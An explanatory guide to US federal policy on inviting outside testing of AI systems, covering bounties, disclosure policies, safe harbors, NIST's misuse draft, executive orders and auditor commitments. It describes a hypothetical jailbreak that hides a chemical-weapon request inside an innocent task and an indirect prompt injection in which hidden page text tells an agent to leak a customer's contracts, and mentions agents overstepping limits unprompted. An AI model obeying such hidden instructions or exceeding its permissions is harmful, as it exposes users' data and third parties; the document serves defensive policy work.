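# Government guidance on inviting outside testing of AI systems for security flaws and misuse risks

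## What outside testing is and what testers look for

Outside testing is the testing of an AI system by people its developer does not employ. They may be academics, independent security researchers, specialist firms, government staff, or customers who notice a problem by chance. They look for security vulnerabilities, which let someone read, change or disrupt data or systems without permission, and for weaknesses that let someone use the AI itself to cause harm. Much of the work is red-teaming, structured testing in which people act as adversaries to find flaws. Federal guidance relevant to outside testing in the United States is voluntary. People who look for security vulnerabilities in traditional software have settled customs for reporting them. According to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford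 HAI), people who study the safety of AI systems had nothing comparable.

### Two reports to one company

A hypothetical company trains its own AI model and sells an assistant that runs on it. Customers connect the assistant to their files so that it can summarise a contract or find an invoice. It can also open web pages, fill in forms and place orders online. One morning, the company receives two reports.

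One report comes from a customer who noticed that the address of each stored file ends in a number. The customer changed the number, and the assistant opened a contract belonging to a different business. Engineers soon find that the program fetched the file without checking that the person asking had a right to it. They add the check and repeat the customer's steps, and the file no longer opens. This kind of security vulnerability is much older than AI and has almost nothing to do with the model.

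The other report comes from a chemist who got around the assistant's usual refusal to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Hiding the request inside a longer, innocent-looking task produced usable instructions in 16 of 20 new conversations. This is a failure of a safeguard, a measure meant to stop an AI system from helping with harmful tasks, such as trained refusals or a filter on requests. No data leaked, and every program ran as intended. The count matters because a model's answers vary between attempts, so a single bad answer may not be reproducible.

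In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish software vulnerabilities that let an attacker compromise the AI system ("effect-on-model") from dangerous capabilities that help an attacker harm others ("effect-on-world"). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had requested the comments, now also lists cyberattacks on AI systems separately from harms that arise from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions in its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies have used for AI since autumn 2026.

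The term "model flaws" covers both reports. The draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) uses it for issues that may lead to misuse risk, the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. NIST's AI testing centre, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, wrote the draft. A weak safeguard is a model flaw. A security vulnerability can be one too, because a thief who gets in and copies the model can run it without the company's filters.

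### Why the chemist's report has no faulty line to patch

People wrote the program that fetches files and can rewrite it, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually, using an enormous number of examples. No single number holds the rule "refuse questions about chemical weapons". Developers train models further to refuse harmful requests, often by having people rate answers and then making the preferred answers more likely. Ee and colleagues warned that this may only make unsafe behaviour less frequent without removing it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observed that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an adversary rewords the request or adds text to it.

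The example company can still reduce the odds of a harmful answer by retraining the model on conversations like the chemist's, putting a filter in front of it, or watching for accounts that keep trying. Suppose retraining cuts the success rate from 16 in 20 to 1 in 20. If each attempt is independent, a person who tries 50 times will still get at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, unless something else stops them first. The lower rate also applies only to wordings that somebody has tried. A stricter filter may turn away chemistry students with ordinary questions.

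In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that supports securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). The proof extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. For the example company, this means watching for variants of the reported problem after closing the chemist's report.

The chemist's finding is also harder to assess than a stranger reading a customer's contract, which anyone can see is a problem. Harm to the public usually takes a chain of tasks, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute pointed out, and a model may help with only some of them. The rest may need materials, equipment or a means of distribution. The institute confined its draft to the risk a model adds beyond what already exists. So somebody who knows chemistry has to judge whether the assistant's instructions are correct and whether they go beyond what a determined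 person could find without it.

### Flaws that belong to both kinds

The two reports make a clean pair, and real ones are often messier. The most important mixed case is indirect prompt injection, which Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, describes as an attack through instructions embedded in content that an AI agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer.)

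Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant to compare three suppliers' prices, and one supplier's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to open the customer's contracts and paste them into a form on the page. If the assistant does so, an outsider has read files without permission, which is a security vulnerability by any definition. The weakness is in the model, which receives the customer's request and the page's text as one sequence of words and has only a learned and unreliable tendency to treat the request as an instruction and the page as material to read. Ordinary code can limit the damage, for instance by making the assistant ask the customer before it sends anything out of a file, but it cannot remove the weakness. The flaw can also add to misuse risk, because a hidden instruction could direct the assistant to harm third parties, for example by flooding another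 firm's website with fake orders.

NIST's catalogue of attacks covers these problems together. According to the OECD's summary, the generative AI part of the 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers direct and indirect prompt injection, "misuse violations" and the security of agents. NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December 2026 on a draft successor that concentrates on attacks against agents. A company that sends security reports to one team and safety reports to another should decide beforehand which team handles reports of hidden instructions, so that they don't go unhandled.

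Sometimes an agent oversteps its limits when no attacker has prompted it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) calls this an "SI control incident". The term excludes actions resulting from prompt injection, because an adversary did, in effect, give the instruction. Outside testers may well encounter SI control incidents, which are neither break-ins nor misuse.

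### Why a company's own tests miss things

The example company has tested its assistant. It probably employs good security engineers but few people, if any, who know how chemical weapons are made. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that such information may be closely guarded and that developers may not have access to the experts they need. A developer cannot easily imitate a real attacker, who may have more time, unusual skills, or equipment the company lacks. General-purpose models are also used in settings their developers never considered.

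Testing before release is also limited by time. Ee and colleagues report that the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release lasted six months. That was long by industry standards, but attackers keep trying after such testing ends.

In-house testers also have a conflict of interest. A serious flaw found the week before a launch delays it, and the testers work for the people who want to launch. Stanford HAI described the general worry as companies that "grade their own homework": developers cited internal red-teaming as evidence of safety but did not release evaluations that anyone else could reproduce. Many of them were among the prominent AI companies that pledged at the White House in July 2023 to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". The Stanford team reviewed seven developers' policies and found that some paid for reports of security flaws but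 few strongly encouraged safety research, and that leading companies' terms of service forbade much of it. The team therefore called for safe harbors, which are promises not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules. The review is nearly two years old, so it is better evidence of companies' incentives than of what any one company does today.

Outside testing also has limits. The chemist can see the assistant's inputs and outputs but not its training data, the design of its filters or the company's logs. So the chemist cannot tell whether the model or a filter failed, whether the company's monitoring had already flagged the account, or how many other people have found the same trick. Ee and colleagues thought that the interfaces companies sell to customers may reveal too little for an accurate assessment, and they wanted developers to build special research access.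 Rehearsing a chemical attack realistically is also no safer when an outsider does it. If an outside test finds nothing, the system may be sound, or the tester may have had too little access or time to find the flaw, and an outsider may be unable to tell which.

### Four ways to bring outsiders in

The loosest arrangement is open reporting. The company publishes a disclosure policy, which explains how to report a flaw and how the company will respond, and accepts reports from anyone. Both of the morning's reports could have arrived this way. Open reporting is easy to set up, but reading the reports takes more work. It catches only what people happen to notice and bother to send.

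In a bounty program, the company also pays people who report flaws that meet its published rules. The payment attracts skilled people who would otherwise spend their evenings on something else. It also affects what they look for, since few will search long for flaws that earn no payment. A company that pays for flaws like the exposed files but not for flaws like the chemist's will mostly receive reports of the first kind.

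A company hires contracted evaluators, either an organisation or a group of experts, for a defined job, perhaps three weeks with the assistant before a release, and can give them access that it would never give the public. Independence is a problem because the company chooses and pays the evaluator. Ee and colleagues asked NIST for standards on how companies select and pay evaluators, who sets the scope and methods, and who decides which results to report and to whom.

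Government evaluators are public employees who test a model, usually by agreement with its developer, and who may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that no contractor does. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and they did not include every leading company. The government needs no invitation to test a model that anyone can download. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro.

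A company can use all four at once. The example company might accept reports from anyone all year, pay bounties for flaws in file access, hire chemists to test each new model before its release, and share that model with the government.

All four are ways of testing a system, which is different from auditing a company's controls. A tester attacks the assistant and records what it does, while an auditor checks whether anyone at the company reads the reports inbox, who can copy the model, and whether engineers made the repairs they promised. The assistant might withstand every attack in a test while reports sit unread for months, and a company with faultless procedures might sell an assistant that the chemist can defeat within hours. A company that has paid for one should therefore not claim to have had the other. Official documents tend to mention the two together. NIST, NSA and CISA, for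 instance, advise organisations to partner with independent external "auditors and evaluators".

### The agencies and their changing names

Five federal bodies matter most here. Several have tasks under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

- NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary guidelines and helps industry to develop voluntary standards.
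- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), inside NIST, is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing; it makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, issues directives on the defence of civilian federal systems and has a part in a clearinghouse that coordinates the finding and patching of software vulnerabilities.
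- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the defence department, decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", which developers may choose to show the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.
- The Justice Department prosecutes computer crime, and under the order it must give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers, so an outside tester has good reason to want permission in writing.

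The order rules out reading its provisions on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence or permit.

CAISSI is the centre's third name. It was the U.S. AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and remain the industry's partner in testing.

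The latest name follows from an order of 29 September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in federal usage. The change is mostly one of wording. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. CAISSI's published list of duties matches CAISI's 2025 list nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

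An "SI system" in a NIST document is just an AI system, the example company's assistant included. Readers from outside government can easily misread the term, because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Anyone searching for federal guidance should try both terms and all three names of the centre. A fourth name is possible, since a June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require the Commerce Department to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST.

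## What federal guidance asks AI companies to do

The federal government's expectations of companies on outside testing are spread across company pledges, a draft guideline and two executive orders, one of which is no longer in force. The draft guideline, NIST AI 800-1, is nearly two years old but is still the most useful of these documents, because it explains in some detail how to deal with people like the chemist. The 2026 measures mostly concern government testers and hired auditors.

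### The 2023 pledges and Executive Order 14110

Seven companies pledged in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in their AI systems. In September 2023 the White House announced similar commitments from eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. These eight promised security testing before release, partly by independent experts, for risks including biosecurity and cybersecurity. They also promised to facilitate "third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities" in their systems, because some problems remain after release.

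The promise required little of companies, since an email address that somebody reads would arguably count as facilitating discovery. The announcement did not specify who counts as an independent expert, how soon a company should reply, or whether "vulnerabilities" includes cases where a chemist persuades the model to answer a request it had refused. A company could thank a customer who found exposed files, ban the chemist for breaking its terms of service, and still meet the literal terms of the promise.

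On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines to help developers red-team their models. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. The rescission removed one of the instructions behind NIST's guideline, whose second draft had appeared that month. It did not affect the companies' pledges, which predated the order and did not depend on it.

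### What the 2025 draft covers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute organized the draft around seven objectives, from identifying misuse risk before training to telling the public how the company manages it. Each objective has practices (things a company might do), recommendations (how to do them well) and documentation (records that could show whether the company carried out the practices and whether they worked). The five practices that matter most for outside testing are 3.1 (model theft), 4.2 (red-teaming of safeguards), 6.3 (reporting channels), 6.4 (disclosure policies and safe harbors) and 6.5 (bounties).

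The draft covers "dual-use foundation models", a category that the institute took from Order 14110. These are models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A model counts even if safeguards normally keep the public from using those abilities. The draft does not cover small specialised models or accidental harm. It is mainly for companies that first develop a model, and it gives a shorter list of suggestions to firms that build products on somebody else's. The example company trained its own model, so the draft addresses it directly if that model is large and capable enough.

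The draft gives less guidance on ordinary security because the institute was writing about misuse. The institute distinguished "unauthorized access", a break-in that reaches the model or information that would help somebody recreate it, from "unauthorized use", in which a person with a legitimate account makes the model do forbidden things. The chemist's trick is unauthorized use. The exposed contracts fit neither term, because the customer saw another business's files but got no closer to copying or misusing the model. The definition of a model flaw includes security vulnerabilities, but read strictly, it covers only those that could lead to misuse. A company that copied this definition into its disclosure policy might leave out the customer's report, so it should add ordinary security vulnerabilities by name.

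### Hiring people to attack the system

To judge the risk of model theft under Practice 3.1, a company considers who might try to steal the model, how skilled they would be, how well the company follows established security standards, and whether an insider might help. It can check its estimate with penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in as a real intruder would. The institute advised considering such testing "when relevant" and did not ask that the testers come from outside. It also suggested recording a summary of the evidence, including any test results.

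In the next practice, 3.2, the institute advised companies to reduce the risk of theft sufficiently before developing a model whose safety depends on secrecy, and to adjust or halt development if they learn that the risk has grown. A company might halt work, for example, if the testers took four days to get from one employee's stolen password to the server that stores the model.

Practice 4.2 is the draft's fullest treatment of testing, with nine recommendations. The aim is to find out whether a well-resourced team can misuse the model in realistic conditions. To avoid making something dangerous, such as a nerve agent, the team may work on a proxy, a safer task that stands in for the harmful one. The institute added the condition that the proxy must be at least as easy as the harmful task, counting the difficulty that safeguards add.

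The example company could set its filter to refuse questions about a harmless compound, then hire chemists to try to get the recipe out of the assistant. If the compound is easier to make than the weapon and the chemists still fail, that is some evidence that an attacker would fail too. If the compound is harder to make, they may fail because the model is bad at difficult chemistry, so the company would learn little about its filter.

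The institute advised companies to choose a team by weighing its expertise, independence from the developer, diversity of perspectives, and freedom from incentives that conflict with its goal. Because independence is only one of these factors, a company could arguably follow the recommendation with its own employees from another department. The institute was more exacting about resources. It asked companies to compare the team's skill, time and equipment with those of a likely attacker and to make up any shortfall, for instance by giving the team extra access or dividing a long task into pieces. Two chemists with three weeks are a poor substitute for a group with a year, but a better one if the company gives them a version of the assistant with its filter switched off.

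The team should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker could learn, and the company should state clearly any details of the safeguards' design that it withholds.

The institute suggested testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside the finished product to find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds. If the chemists get working instructions from the model without safeguards but not from the finished product, the company learns that its safeguards help and that a stolen copy of the model would be dangerous. If they get nothing useful even without safeguards, a gap in the safeguards matters less, at least for that weapon.

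A hired team also needs permission, since a company's terms of service may forbid the testing it hired the team to do. The institute advised companies to try to minimise legal and institutional obstacles and to consider protections "such as waiving terms of service and legal liability".

The guidance suggests that companies record the risk each exercise addressed, its goal, the team's composition and expertise, and the resources, access and time the team had. The record should also include a summary of the results and the team's feedback on what they mean. An entry of "Red team found no critical issues" would fall well short. A useful entry might state that two chemists worked for 15 days with the filter on and no access to logs, that 3 of 40 attempts produced partly correct instructions, and that the chemists expected to do better with more time. The feedback lets testers record their disagreement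 if the company concludes too much from a short test that found little.

A company should take these results into account when planning a release. It should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, and should consider red-teaming again after adding new ones. If it cannot manage the remaining risk, it should decide whether to change or delay the launch. The institute also suggested leaving a margin of safety for what attackers learn after release.

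### Inviting reports from people the company did not hire

Practice 6.3 covers reports of past misuse and of issues that could lead to misuse. The institute advised companies to "protect and reward" people who report such issues. It also advised them to set up a formal process for handling concerns from the public, employees and contractors "in a timely fashion", but did not suggest a number of days.

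The records include a summary of the company's reporting policies. The institute also suggested an internal list of possible limitations in the company's evaluations and safeguards, deficiencies in its risk management, and errors in its past disclosures. This list would be among the most helpful documents for the next team of hired testers, if the company were willing to share it.

Under Practice 6.4, a company should publish a disclosure policy for model flaws that includes how researchers share a flaw with the public. It should also publish a safe harbor that protects external safety researchers who act in good faith and comply with the policy.

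That last condition matters because the company writes the disclosure policy. If the policy forbids any attempt to get past the filter, almost no useful research on safeguards will qualify for protection. The draft's glossary also doesn't define "good faith", so researchers would have to guess how the company's lawyers interpret it.

The institute also asked companies to consider supporting vetted external researchers, for example by giving them access to models with fewer safeguards. A chemist would then not have to get past the model's safety filter before studying what information it can give about weapons. The institute left companies to decide how to vet these researchers.

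The records for Practice 6.4 are the two policies, a summary of the commitment not to take legal action, and a description of how vetted researchers get access. An outsider could check within minutes whether a company has published the policies, but it is much harder to check whether the company follows them, because the records don't include how many researchers it has banned or how many access requests it has refused.

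Under Practice 6.5, a company should set up a bounty program that rewards researchers for finding model flaws and reporting them under the disclosure policy, and should consider borrowing from software vendors' existing programs. It should keep a record of the bounty terms and how to submit a flaw. The institute left open how much to pay and how to price a trick that works in 16 conversations out of 20. The bounties should cover model flaws, which include weak safeguards, so a company that pays only for bugs like the exposed files has not followed the practice.

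### How firm the wording is

The draft directly recommends that companies "publish" a disclosure policy and a safe harbor, "establish" a bounty program and "provide" the red team with information. It tends to use "consider" where a company would have to give something up, such as access to a less protected model, a waiver of legal liability, or extra resources for an outmatched red team. All four recommendations in Practice 3.1 are things to consider, so a company could decide against penetration testing after considering it and still truthfully report that it had followed the advice.

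The whole document is voluntary, including its direct instructions. The institute described its practices as suggestions that may not suit every context, and companies can apply them as they "deem appropriate and proportionate". A company that prefers another method can keep similar records and explain why that method works at least as well.

This flexibility was reasonable because methods for evaluating safeguards were immature, as the institute acknowledged, and a strict rule might have locked in a poor one. But it also makes it hard to judge companies against the draft. A company that runs a bounty program and opens its models to vetted testers could claim to follow NIST AI 800-1, and so could one that has only a reporting address and written reasons for doing no more.

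The documentation lists partly remedy this. An official or a large customer who hears that claim can ask for the records under Practices 4.2 and 6.4 and see what the company did. The company may withhold sensitive details, or in some cases share them only with national security authorities, but it should at least be able to show who tested what and for how long.

### The draft's uncertain status

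It is unclear whether NIST has finalised, replaced or dropped the draft. The January 2025 text is a second public draft, which the institute issued for comment. Since then, Trump has rescinded one of the orders it rests on, and the institute's name and focus have changed. But the institute also cited the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that an executive order cannot repeal, so the rescission alone did not prevent NIST from finishing the draft.

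A company can still use the five practices as a checklist, but it should cite them as a 2025 draft rather than current NIST policy. An official who wants to build on them should first ask CAISI about the draft's current status.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, is narrower than NIST's draft. It is mainly about cyberattacks, whereas the draft deals with many kinds of misuse, from chemical weapons to sexual images of real people. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security. According to the Federal Register text, a classified assessment of "advanced cyber capabilities" determines which models count as covered frontier models, so the order might not cover a model that is excellent at chemistry but mediocre at hacking.

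Government staff assess the model. The developer and the government then jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive it before its general release. The purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. For instance, an electricity company might use a model that is good at finding security holes to repair its own systems before criminals can use the same model. The company may notice flaws in the model, but the order does not ask it to look for any.

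The order's provisions on frontier models mention researchers only as people with whom agencies may share assessments "as appropriate". The chemist has no role in this process, and the order's clearinghouse covers software vulnerabilities, not weak safeguards.

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework for developers to submit their models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would begin using it. CBS News later confirmed in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had still not released the document.

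Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a list of the hacking tasks that most worry the NSA would help hackers. Secrecy is harder to defend for administrative matters, such as how a developer applies, what confidentiality it gets and how officials pick trusted partners. When these procedures are secret, small companies cannot prepare for them and independent testers cannot point out their gaps.

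The Congressional Research Service said a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The 30 days allowed are about a sixth of the time spent evaluating GPT-4 before its release. Companies that take part may face probing questions about their red-teaming results, which will be easier to answer if they have kept the records described in Practice 4.2.

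Participation may also be less voluntary than it looks. The research service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a developer deciding whether to cooperate knows the government can also impose restrictions.

### The Joint Commitment and its auditors

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting Trump at the White House, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball traces the push for an agreement to a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, over which OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit.

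The signatories agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended). They also agreed to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. They accepted third-party evaluation and a board-level committee, independent of management, to review progress reports on their controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the agreement leaves room for later federal legislation.

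On 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines for four central goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still calls the accord "nonbinding".

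On this timetable, the companies choose their auditors before settling the standards the auditors would presumably apply. The auditors can spend the first weeks learning how each company works, but if they reach a verdict early, they may be judging a company only by its own rules.

The qualifications of the auditors are also in dispute. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors and sees a "giant loophole" in the accord. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for the accord to include rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and rules on accreditation would probably bring it business. Their concern is still reasonable, because a company that must hire an auditor within four weeks, with no quality standard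 to meet, will be tempted to choose whichever firm is quickest and least troublesome.

Londono (2026) takes a more favourable view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing the most advanced AI unanswered.

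Even with better auditors, the accord would have a more basic limit for outside testing. An audit is not a test, so a company can pass one without anyone attempting what the chemist did. Some signatories may hire red teams to satisfy the provisions on third-party evaluation. But Duball's account of the four points mentions no disclosure policy, safe harbor or bounty, and so nothing for someone who finds a flaw without being under contract to the company.

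The 2023 pledges were more open in this respect, and Nvidia has signed both a 2023 pledge and the new accord. Trump seemed doubtful that outsiders could achieve much, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

### The draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment, which gives it an opportunity to make the role of outside testers clearer. The draft succeeds the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, a voluntary guide that the U.S. AI Safety Institute had recommended using alongside its own draft on misuse. NIST's diagram for the new version shows four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

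NIST's one-sentence summary of the draft does not mention outside testing, so anyone judging the framework needs to check whether the text includes the substance of Practices 6.3 to 6.5. The most important parts are a disclosure policy that covers weak safeguards and a safe harbor for people who report them. If these are missing, reviewers can propose adding them during the comment period.

The table compares the measures, except for the October 2026 key practices, which concern agents that overstep their limits during training and evaluation. "Independent researchers" here means people who have no contract with the company or the government.

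| Measure | Status | Security vulnerabilities | Misuse risk | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | Voluntary company pledges | Yes | Yes, in testing before release | Invited to find and report vulnerabilities |
| Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded in January 2025 | Yes, through guidelines on red-teaming | Yes, through the same guidelines | No direct invitation |
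| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Voluntary; current status unclear | Those that could lead to misuse | Yes | Invited, with a disclosure policy, safe harbor and bounties |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force; voluntary for developers; testing framework unpublished | Yes, in software generally | Cyberattacks only | Not invited to test; may receive assessments |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Nonbinding | Partly: controls on models that hack other systems | Partly: monitoring of capabilities | No invitation reported; companies hire auditors |
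| SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | Draft, open for comment | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |

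## Choosing how an agency can encourage testing

NIST can advise the example company to publish a disclosure policy but cannot require it to. Other parts of the government have more leverage. An official who wants outside testing to become normal can issue guidelines, offer a model policy for companies to copy, write conditions into government contracts, pay for reports about the government's own systems, or ask Congress for a law.

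| Means | Who can use it | What it can require of a company | Time before it takes effect | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidelines | NIST (including CAISSI), CISA | Nothing | Months to years | Companies ignore them or adopt the easy parts |
| Model policy | NIST, CISA, the Justice Department | Nothing, though it saves drafting | Weeks to months | Companies publish the text and neglect the reports |
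| Purchasing conditions | Any agency in its own contracts; a federal council for all of them | Whatever the contract states | The next contract, or a year or more for a government-wide rule | Companies that don't sell to the government escape, and agencies grant waivers |
| Agency-run bounty | An agency with money and control of the system | A supplier's cooperation, if the contract provides for it | Months | It covers only the agency's own systems and stops when the money does |
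| Statute | Congress | A legal duty, with penalties | Years, if it passes | It stalls, or locks in a poor method |

### How federal agencies came to accept reports from strangers

Before 2020, people who found a security hole in a federal website often could not tell where to report it. Some heard nothing back, and others kept quiet because they feared legal action. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* required civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies to fix these problems.

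Every policy had to state which systems people could test and how, where to send a report, and when to expect an acknowledgement. Agencies had to accept anonymous reports and promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research. They could not restrict testing to vetted people or US citizens. They could ask a reporter to wait a reasonable time before publishing a flaw, but could not forbid publication.

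CISA released a draft directive in November 2019, which Manfra (2019) announced in *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together*, and issued the final version on 2 September 2020. The White House budget office released a matching memorandum the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020). Agencies had 30 days to list a working security contact for each web domain and 180 days to publish a policy. They then had to add systems every 90 days until, after two years, the policy covered everything reachable from the internet. The process took almost three years from draft to full coverage, even though CISA could compel the agencies and the policies dealt with familiar types of flaw.

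CISA also made compliance easy to check. Each agency had to post its policy at the same place on its main website, so a simple scan could find the agencies without one. Agencies also had to submit quarterly figures, including the number of valid reports and the median time to fix a flaw. Guidance for AI companies could easily include both measures.

CISA's *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023) describes a shared service for receiving vulnerability reports, which CISA launched in July 2021. Cybersecurity Dive reported that agencies fixed 872 vulnerabilities through the service in 2023, 78% more than the year before. Part of the increase came from growing participation, so it isn't evidence that federal systems became less secure or that researchers became more skilled. Only 15% of the submissions were valid, so someone had to read and reject between five and six reports for each valid one.

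These figures are good evidence that outsiders will find real security vulnerabilities if they have somewhere to report them. They provide little evidence about weak safeguards, which are harder to confirm and fix.

CISA could not have sent the same order to an AI developer. Its power comes from a statute on the government's own information systems, and excludes national security systems and some systems run by the military and intelligence agencies. NIST's companion document, Special Publication 800-216 (2023), also focuses on federal systems. It supplies a method to accompany the obligation created by the directive, recommending how the government should organise the offices that receive reports and coordinate their work. Congress had asked for such guidelines in the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020.

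### Guidelines and policies for companies to copy

CISA can only encourage private companies to allow outside testing. In July 2026 it joined the NSA (2026) and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in publishing a guide for software makers and online services, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, the guide calls for a public policy that explains how to submit reports, which tests the company permits and what happens during the review. It also recommends safe-harbor language, as the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) notes. Jamison describes the guide as covering vulnerabilities in software, hardware and networks. These clearly include the exposed contracts, but the example company could follow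 the guide fully and still have no procedure for the chemist.

A model policy goes further than a guide by supplying text that organisations can adopt. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* lets agencies change most of the text but strongly recommends keeping its wording on authorization, the part in which the agency permits the research. With standard wording, a company's lawyers can approve text that other organisations already use, and researchers don't have to interpret a new set of promises for every company they test.

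NIST and CISA could publish a version for AI developers. It would need to name misuse risks as well as security vulnerabilities, and to ask for evidence suited to misuse, such as the number of attempts made and how many succeeded. HackerOne (2024), which runs bounty programs for other organizations, asked NIST for a similar technical guide setting out the purpose, methods, goals and measures of each kind of AI test. It also recommended a separate process for flaws unrelated to security and safety, such as bias, because assessing them takes different skills. HackerOne would gain business from such guidance, but its point about skills is sound and also applies to the chemist's report.

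The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, added in its own comments to NIST that testing should be only one component of a security program. This matters for templates in particular, because a company can adopt one without hiring anyone to handle the reports that come in. The example company could copy a template in an afternoon and then leave the chemist's report unread for months.

### The government as a buyer

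Agencies can use the terms of federal contracts to impose conditions on companies they have no power to regulate. CISA did this in June 2026 with a directive on software updates. The directive does not apply to contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts so that suppliers running federal systems can meet its requirements, according to the law-firm briefing *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

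The *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2025*, a pending bill, would use contracts to spread disclosure policies. It would cover contractors whose contracts reach a set value and any contractor that runs a federal information system for an agency. The White House budget office would have 180 days to recommend contract wording, and the council that maintains federal purchasing rules would have another 180 days to act on it. A rule could therefore take about a year after the bill became law.

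Agency heads could waive the requirement for national security or research purposes if they notified Congress within 30 days. These exceptions could be large for AI. An agency trying out an experimental model might well qualify for the research waiver, even though outsiders would probably find the most flaws in a new model. The bill also covers only "security vulnerabilities" in contractors' information systems, a term from cybersecurity law that would probably not include a model giving out dangerous chemical information.

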